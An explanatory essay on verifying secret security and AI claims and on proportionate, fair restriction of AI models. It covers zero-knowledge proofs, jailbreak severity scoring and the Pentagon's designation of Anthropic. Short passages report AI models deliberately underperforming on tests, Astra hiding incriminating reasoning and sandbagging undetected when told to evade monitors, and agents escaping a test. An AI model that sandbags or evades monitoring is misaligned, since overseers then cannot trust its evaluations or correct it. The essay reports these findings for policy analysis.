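A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that someone has a solution without revealing the solution. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that such a proof is possible for anything that has an ordinary checkable proof.

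In March 2026, Google let others verify a security finding without showing them how to exploit it. Its researchers had found how a future quantum computer could use fewer resources to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* states that the company consulted the US government and chose this method to avoid providing "a roadmap for bad actors".

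The secret was a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the circuit's SHA-256 digest and a proof that the circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (the units of a quantum computer's memory) and 17 million operations. To make the proof, Google ran a public program that simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs and checked every answer. The digest determined the inputs, so Google could not simply choose ones that the circuit got right.

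A circuit that was wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would almost certainly fail. One that was wrong on 0.1 per cent would pass about once in 8,000 tries (0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00012), so someone determined to cheat could keep making small changes until a version passed. That hardly matters for this attack, which can tolerate rare errors.

Google's program was a more serious weakness. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof that Google's software accepted. The program counted the most resource-intensive operations, called Toffoli gates, but did not check that the code number for each operation was valid. By using invalid numbers, the company made the program perform these operations without counting them. It also exploited a second fault to erase information in a way that no real quantum computer could. The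 forged proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, while Google's circuit had more than two million Toffoli gates.

Google fixed the faults, and its scientific result still stands. But anyone who relied on the original proof also relied, perhaps unknowingly, on Google's code being correct. Trail of Bits found the faults only because Google had published the program, which is a good reason to insist that checking software be public even when the evidence is secret.

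The circuit did not stay secret for long. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of similar cost about two months later. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method, had expected this because the main ideas were in his team's earlier papers. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) lists 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates for Schrottenloher's version, compared with 1,175 and 2.7 million for Google's. Outsiders could then examine a complete circuit, which confirmed that such an attack was possible at roughly the cost Google had stated.

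Zero-knowledge proofs can also help people check AI systems. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that customers get the model it tested, even if the weights stay secret. The proof would not show that the response was harmless or that the company's classifiers were on. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which may be acceptable for spot checks but not for every conversation.

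### Sealed test environments

A test of an AI model often involves two secrets, the developer's weights and the tester's questions. A sealed computing environment can protect both, in an approach called remote attestation. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists this approach as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

The developer and the tester first agree on a test program. The developer then encrypts the model's weights, the tester encrypts the questions, and both send them to a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The processor computes digests of the model, the questions and the program, runs the test and releases only the score. It signs the score and the digests with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that this model got this score on this test.

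A sealed test can certify more than the other methods because it covers the model, the questions and the result together. But outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to read the protected memory. Even with a genuine certificate, the score will be misleading if the questions are too easy or the model deliberately underperforms. Users also need evidence that the certified model is the one on sale.

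### Who gets to know

Even when a claim is well confirmed, secrecy leaves the details with companies and governments. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected to this during the December events. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that, as he understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to information if they spoke. NIST declared confidence in its post-quantum standards, but apparently only in response to Anthropic's published research on lattices, and it did not name the algorithms affected by the secret discovery.

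Other people offered hints and guesses about the undisclosed details. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the discovery affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main kinds of encryption on the web. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Someone running a hospital network could not tell from these statements which systems to replace first. Soghoian feared a rushed and expensive migration that would itself cause failures. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the affected standards were still secret on 6 December.

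Governments also have a reason to keep such knowledge secret, because they can use an undisclosed weakness to spy. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about these particular weaknesses, which outsiders have no way of finding out.

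The usual reply is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells whoever can fix it, then publishes the details once they have had time to do so. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in July. For software, Trail of Bits describes the best practice as waiting 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing full details. The secrecy is temporary, so outsiders can eventually check the claim.

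Outsiders can check the software flaws that Mythos Preview found once somebody fixes them, because Anthropic can then publish the details and anyone can test the old version of the program. That is how Aisle could try smaller models on the published flaws. Outsiders have to take the unpublished ones on trust, and slow repairs prolong the secrecy. Anthropic acknowledged in its July post that people were struggling to sort, verify and fix flaws as fast as models found them. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer software has become, and readers also need the number fixed.

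Coordinated disclosure is harder when the flaw is in the mathematics of a widely used code, because no single company can issue a fix and everyone has to move to a different code. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving by mid-2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If the companies wait for everyone to move, the details of the flaw could stay secret for years.

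The secret may not last. Gidney points out that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find. He concluded from Google's experiment that "we should just publish openly". His argument is strongest for attacks that need a quantum computer nobody has built. If an attack would work on today's machines, immediate publication could expose everyone who had not yet switched away from the vulnerable system.

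Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods. They could reduce the need for trust, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing a cryptographic digest of their reports and setting a date to review the secrecy. The digest would let readers check, once the reports were released, that they had not been changed. The companies could also show the evidence to cryptographers outside government who would be free to say publicly whether they agreed.

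## Matching restrictions to the risk shown

After confirming that a danger is real, a government still has to decide what to do about it. If it learns of a working jailbreak, it can ask the developer to watch for people using the jailbreak or take the model away from everyone. European judges have long had to decide whether government measures go too far, and their test works reasonably well for AI.

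### The proportionality test

The proportionality test comes from German law, and courts now apply versions of it under European Union law and the European Convention on Human Rights. A public authority that restricts someone's rights has to justify the restriction in four steps.

A restriction first needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing attacks on hospitals rather than protecting a favoured company from a competitor. The authority should also state the aim narrowly. Officials can check whether a measure stops untrained people from using a particular model to write attack code, whereas almost any measure could be said to serve "national security".

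The restriction must also be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that had shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of the British financial market because of Iran's nuclear programme. The majority found that the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other banks posed too. A government that restricts one AI model while equally capable ones stay on sale is open to the same objection.

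A restriction is necessary only if no lighter measure would achieve the aim equally well. Before suspending a whole model, officials would have to explain why a filter on certain requests would not be enough. If the filter would stop half the attacks and a suspension would stop nearly all of them, the suspension could still be necessary.

The last step, balance, requires the restriction to prevent more harm than it causes, including harm to people who have nothing to do with the danger. A suspension could pass the first three steps and still fail this one if it prevented a few minor thefts but cut thousands of clinics off from software they rely on.

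American courts use related ideas in some areas, such as free speech, but have no general test of this kind, so a company challenging a US government order cannot rely on one. Outsiders can still use the four steps to judge whether an order was reasonable.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Restricting a model can prevent only its marginal risk, the harm that would not have happened without that model. If nine other models would write the same attack code just as readily, restricting the tenth would barely hinder an attacker.

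The baseline, meaning what attackers can already do with other tools, keeps changing. It rises when a competitor releases a better model. If someone publishes a capable model's weights, the rise is permanent. The baseline can also fall, for example if all developers tighten their safeguards. A restriction can therefore become pointless, or newly important, even if the restricted model stays the same.

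In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic explained that it wants the model's classifiers to stop it from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic accepts Fable 5 finding flaws that many models can find, because it believes defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. As other companies' models improve, Anthropic can allow Fable 5 to find more flaws.

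With a moving baseline, small increases in risk can add up, as they could in Anthropic's model-to-model comparisons. If each new model raises the total risk by 10 per cent, and regulators consider 10 per cent too little to act on, the risk will more than double after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Measuring against a fixed date avoids this problem. Anthropic suggests using the models of 2023 as the baseline for one kind of biological weapon.

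Officials deciding whether to suspend a single model need the current baseline, because it determines how much the suspension would achieve. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the whole industry needs stricter rules.

### Measures from light to heavy

Developers and governments can choose from roughly six kinds of measure.

| Measure | Main cost | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Less privacy; interrupted work | OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can stop a task |
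| Tighter classifier | More harmless requests blocked | Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers more cautiously than those of earlier models |
| Vetted users only | Legitimate users shut out | Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for selected defenders and infrastructure providers |
| Staged release | Some users wait longer than others | OpenAI lets a few testers use Astra's strongest hacking abilities before other defenders |
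| Delay | Everyone waits | OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August |
| Recall | People lose a tool they already depend on | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June |

The order is only approximate. A classifier that blocks a million people's harmless questions may do more damage than a vetting rule that affects a few hundred specialists. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that when Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September, it told customers to expect 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity. The drop suggests that the earlier setting was very restrictive. It also shows that a company can loosen a classifier within months, although customers' complaints and a coming share sale gave Anthropic commercial reasons to do so.

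OpenAI used several of these measures for Astra. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had stronger evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

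Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is an example of the vetted-users measure listed above, which OpenAI applied to only one set of abilities and planned to relax in stages.

The decision does fairly well on the four-part test. Its aim is legitimate, and it is suitable as long as the public cannot unlock the reserved abilities with a jailbreak. A classifier alone would probably not work equally well, because security professionals and criminals often make the same requests. As Anthropic points out in its post, the difference is who is doing the work and who has authorised it, and a classifier cannot easily check either from the request.

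The balance step is the hardest for OpenAI to meet. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Small organisations probably lose the most, since a hospital with two IT staff is less likely to become a tester than a large security company. The limits are easier to justify for a few weeks than for a year.

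Monitoring alone would have been a less restrictive option, but there is some evidence that it would not have been enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall, so these results are better evidence of what the model can hide than of how it usually behaves.

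### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

To choose between these measures, officials need to know how serious a jailbreak is. Developers and governments have had no agreed way to describe severity. In the same post, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

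An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
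| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Much skilled prompting | Little effort or expertise |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it confidential | Already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is. Assessors may use their judgement to raise the provisional level, but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the problem soon.

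Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs use. The flaw came to light in December 2021 and received the maximum severity score of 10, according to Beraud (2024), writing for the software company Red Hat. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

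Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so it helped write the standard that governments might use to judge its own products. The rule about zero capability gain also matches what Anthropic argued when it lost Fable 5 in June. The rule is still sensible because it applies the idea of marginal risk. But the result depends heavily on who measures the gain, because a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to find no gain.

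*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls the four criteria a solid foundation. Its author would prefer an independent body to own the scale, and discloses that he helped to found a rival scoring project at OWASP, a security non-profit. He also objects that the scale ignores where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

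He also warns that officials could misuse a CJS level by treating it as an instruction to restrict a model. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which US agencies misused in the same way. For years they used CVSS scores to set deadlines for repairing software, although the scores did not measure whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The government has since replaced that approach.

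Adding up the scores can also give a fairly harmless jailbreak the same total as a dangerous one. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known, easy and broad jailbreak that barely helps an attacker would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A jailbreak that is just as broad and easy but is hard to discover and gives experts dangerous new abilities would score 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13. The rules would let assessors raise the level of the second jailbreak but not lower the level of the first.

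### Comparing expected harms

Another way to choose a measure is to estimate how much harm it would prevent and subtract its cost. The figures in the following example are invented.

A jailbreak lets people use a model to attack hospital networks. Officials think there is a 2 per cent chance that, within three months, someone will use it to do $5 billion of damage that they could not have done with other tools. The expected harm is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. The officials consider three measures:

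- A tighter classifier would prevent 60 per cent of the expected harm and cost users $8 million in blocked work.
- Limiting hacking tasks to vetted users would prevent 80 per cent and cost $35 million.
- A recall would prevent 90 per cent, because some attackers already have the code they need, and cost $100 million.

The net benefit of each measure is the expected harm multiplied by the share it prevents, minus its cost. For the classifier, this is $100 million × 0.6 − $8 million, or $52 million. The table shows how the results change if the true probability is ten times lower or higher.

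| Measure | Net benefit at 0.2% | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **$0** | $0 | $0 |
| Tighter classifier | −$2 million | **$52 million** | $592 million |
| Vetted users only | −$27 million | $45 million | $765 million |
| Recall | −$91 million | −$10 million | **$800 million** |

The officials should do nothing at the lowest probability, tighten the classifier at the middle one, and recall the model at the highest. An estimate for a new kind of risk could quite plausibly be off by a factor of ten, so two competent officials could look at the same jailbreak and recommend opposite actions.

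If the officials consider the three probabilities equally likely, the average is 7.4 per cent and the expected harm is $370 million. Limiting hacking tasks to vetted users then has the highest net benefit, at $261 million, compared with $233 million for a recall and $214 million for the classifier. The limit isn't the best measure in any column of the table, but it is at most $35 million worse than the best one, while a recall could be $91 million worse and the classifier $208 million worse.

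Better evidence could be worth more than any of these measures. If a week of testing would show which probability was right, the officials could tighten the classifier in the meantime, at a cost of about $600,000, and then decide. This works only if little can go wrong in a week. The calculation also leaves out the fact that the $100 million cost of a recall falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and dollars are a poor measure of what happens to patients when a hospital's network fails.

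### Anthropic's six-week delay

A long delay can still do little to serve its aim. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a new model first learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

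The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. If the aim was to give the world more time before dangerous AI arrives, the delay was barely suitable.

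Amodei described a different aim in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Whether the delay serves that aim depends on what the staff do with the six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects. This effort is a good sign, but it doesn't show that alignment or security has improved.

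One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might spend the time on later training for models it had already pretrained, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic could answer this by publishing the security and alignment standard it requires before pretraining. Its embedded evaluators could then report in January whether it had met that standard.

The delay does better on necessity. Improving security while training the model would have been less of a burden on Anthropic, but the weights could then have been stolen before the improvements were finished. The delay also does better when burdens are weighed against benefits, because a company needs less justification to restrict itself than a government needs to restrict others. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about how much Anthropic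 loses, even if the world gains only a few days.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects this wait to achieve more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps doing it while AI takes over AI research. In the group's model, the wait postpones the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

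Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little, because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might buy an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's.

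### Whether to wait for evidence

Advocates of evidence-based policy want governments to restrict AI only in response to demonstrated risks. Without an estimate of the risk, nobody can tell whether a measure is necessary or does more good than harm. Predictions can also be badly wrong, and a restriction based on what specialists and forecasters expected from the laboratory trial with novices would have relied on a large overestimate. Requiring evidence also makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

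Critics reply that the evidence may come too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover adds that thieves could steal a company's methods before it has built any model that an auditor would block.

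The critics also object that developers control much of the evidence. A rule that restricts only models with demonstrated dangers could make this worse, because a company is less likely to have to act on a danger it doesn't look for. Westover makes a similar point about hacking tests, which companies might run less often if a bad result could stop a release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

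Westover also believes there is already enough evidence to slow down, citing the attack on Hugging Face. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as evidence. An incident in which agents escaped from a test shows that developers can lose control of their systems, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is or that a particular new model would cause one.

Westover accepts that precaution has drawbacks. A pause could last too long, delay the benefits of AI and let a hostile country build powerful systems first. Auditors working without a mature science of risk might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Lifland nevertheless wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

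The more burdensome a measure is, the more evidence a government should need to impose it. Requiring a developer to test its model and share the results is a small burden, so a plausible concern is enough to justify it. This requirement also reduces the developer's control over the evidence. A recall needs much stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is so large and so hard to reverse that even a small chance of it justifies a recall.

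### Triggers, waiting periods and expiry dates

Developers can decide in advance which findings will lead to which measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works this way, and Astra was the first model to trigger its rules for the Critical level. The company slowed development when it could not rule out the dangerous ability, several weeks before concluding that the model had it. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to supervision by a board committee.

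A fixed waiting period applies whatever safety testing finds. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digest of each new version's weights with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a set period, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Because all such models must wait, a company gains nothing by failing to look for problems. The drawback is that harmless models wait as long as dangerous ones.

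The proposal makes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model was already causing damage, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to respond to it. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke that permission within a set time.

Governments could make urgent restrictions expire after, say, 14 days unless officials renew them. They could then act on incomplete evidence without making a mistake permanent. Expiry dates also help because what people can do without the model changes, so a jailbreak that is serious in June may add nothing by September. They are less suitable for a ban on publishing a model's weights, because a government cannot usefully reimpose the ban once the weights are public.

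Another option is to tie the end of a restriction to a condition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. A condition keeps a restriction from lapsing before the problem is fixed, but a vague or impossible condition can keep the restriction in place indefinitely.

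Expiry dates help only if renewal takes some effort. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Officials who want to renew a restriction on an AI model could be required to repeat the original test, compare the model with those then on sale, and show that it still adds a serious risk.

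## Fair procedure when a claim leads to a restriction

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken restriction lasts but does not help officials avoid the mistake. They may misread a test, rely on results from an outdated version of a model, or believe a competitor's exaggerated report. The developer often knows the facts that would correct these errors, so officials are likely to decide better and more fairly if they hear from the developer first.

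### The elements in order

A developer first needs notice that officials are considering a restriction. It cannot respond to a letter that mentions only "national security concerns", but if the letter identifies the model version, the kind of request and the feared harm, engineers can start on a fix the same day. Advance notice can backfire, because a company that expects a ban on publishing a model's weights could publish them before the ban takes effect. In such cases, officials may have to impose a short freeze on publication when they give notice.

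The developer then needs the evidence. For an alleged jailbreak, this means the prompts, the answers, the model's settings and the comparison with other models. Without the comparison, the developer can confirm that the technique works but cannot dispute the claim that it adds danger.

The developer's deadline for answering should depend on how long the evidence takes to check. Engineers can rerun a set of prompts in a day, and testing five rival models might take a week, but a developer given ten days could not repeat an eight-week laboratory trial. If the danger is too urgent to wait for the check, officials can make a temporary decision and leave the question open.

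An impartial decision-maker has no stake in the result and did not investigate the case. Agencies often separate the staff who investigate from the official who decides, though both usually answer to the same minister. A court is more independent, but few judges know much about language models. Technical experts understand the evidence better, but many have worked for a developer or hope to.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker must be. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", is easy to misapply to catastrophes. Officials could almost never act if they had to show that a disaster was more likely than not. But it could be reasonable to require them to show that a model more likely than not creates a certain level of risk, such as a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If the law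 requires only "a risk", the decision-maker has to choose that level.

Written reasons should connect the evidence to the measure and explain why a lighter one would not be enough, as the proportionality test requires. They are most useful if officials have to write them before acting. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend it later with new reasons.

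Someone other than the original decision-maker should be able to review the decision. Lawmakers have to choose how far the reviewer defers to officials and whether the restriction stays in force during the review. If it does, a developer that wins after six months may already have lost its customers.

Officials should reconsider a decision when there is new evidence, for example that the developer has fixed the flaw or that a rival has released an equally capable model. They can reject repeated applications that contain nothing new, but they need a deadline for answering the others. They should also be able to reopen a case against a model they once cleared.

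### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and acting first

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, but it does not specify the process. The leading test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials concluded, mainly from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He argued that they should have held a hearing before stopping the payments, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

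Under the test, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the public interest, including the cost of the safeguard. Eldridge could recover the missed payments if he won later, and doctors' written reports were fairly reliable, so an earlier hearing would have added little. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited for one.

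An AI company with many products may resemble Eldridge, and a start-up that sells only one model may be closer to the welfare recipients. The risk of error is high for both because the science is new. But delaying a restriction can also do harm.

When the danger is urgent enough, officials should suspend a model first and hold the hearing straight afterwards. Suppose a suspension costs users $2 million a day, and officials who have not heard from the developer are wrong 30 per cent of the time. A hearing takes five days and, for simplicity, always exposes a mistake. Suspending the model before the hearing costs users an extra $10 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents a $5 billion attack that has more than a 1 in 500 chance of happening in those five days. Holding the hearing prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 25 × $2 million, or $15 million, because without it a mistaken suspension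 would last 30 days instead of five.

American courts have long allowed some restrictions to take effect before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The later hearing has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York could suspend a racehorse trainer after a drug test on his horse, but the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards.

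In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank president. A grand jury had already indicted him, which was some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. An independent evaluator's finding could provide similar assurance about a restriction on an AI model, and might justify a longer wait for a decision than an official's suspicion would.

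### Evidence that the developer cannot see

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The ruling is a useful precedent for an AI developer, but much less useful if the decisive evidence is classified.

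American judges sometimes read classified evidence in private, without the other side present. This protects the secret, but the judge hears only the government's explanation of the evidence. A summary gives the excluded party something to respond to. However, the government usually writes it, and a sentence such as "testing showed that the safeguards were inadequate" would not tell a developer which safeguards to defend.

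Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. A special advocate reading a report on a jailbreak might therefore miss that the testers had used an old version of the model, which the developer's engineers would notice at once. In cases about restrictions on terrorism suspects, British courts have required the government to disclose enough for the suspect to give the advocate effective instructions.

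The second *Kadi* case (2013) was about sanctions on a Saudi businessman. The EU's Court of Justice held that judges may consider evidence that the person concerned has not seen, but must ask whether it deserves less weight because that person could not challenge it.

Secrecy can also prove unnecessary. In the Bank Mellat case, the UK Supreme Court held a closed session to consider a secret judgment, then found nothing in it that affected its own reasoning. A majority ruled that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before shutting it out of the market.

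Disclosing evidence may be easier in AI cases than in terrorism cases, because the technical evidence usually concerns the developer's own product. Showing a jailbreak to a few of the developer's security-cleared engineers adds little danger, since they already have access to the model without safeguards. The government has a stronger reason to hide how it learned that a foreign group was using the jailbreak. It could show the technical evidence to the engineers and the intelligence to a special advocate.

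### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The two later disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

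One of the two laws the department relied on concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the Secretary must first determine in writing that the action is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Another law firm, Willkie Farr & Gallagher, found no sign in the announcements that anyone had made the required finding of risk (*Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026).

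The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to object before the agency decides. An agency can postpone these steps for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic received a notice on 4 March and petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The department's written determination, which gave its full reasons, was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after the petition.

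Anthropic asked the department on 17 April to rescind the designation, as MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* reported. The department upheld it in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. The answer came from the same department that had made the original decision, at least six weeks after the company asked.

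Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to block the other designation on 8 April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August the San Francisco court found the designation before it unlawful, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process before acting. The department's behaviour also did not fit its stated reasons. Officials had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its technology as essential to national security, and had kept negotiating with it after calling it a threat.

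In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued reliance on Claude a national security risk. The different laws and deference each partly explain the split. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the same court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

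Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong argument that the restriction was unnecessary. The department could answer that contractors might still build Claude into systems the department had to rely on, though a contract term could probably have dealt with that.

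The designation is a poor model of giving notice and reasons, even though one version survived in court. Its scope was also unclear. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said during the litigation that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, which contractors needed to know in February. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves other contractors uncertain too, because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.

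### The EU AI Act

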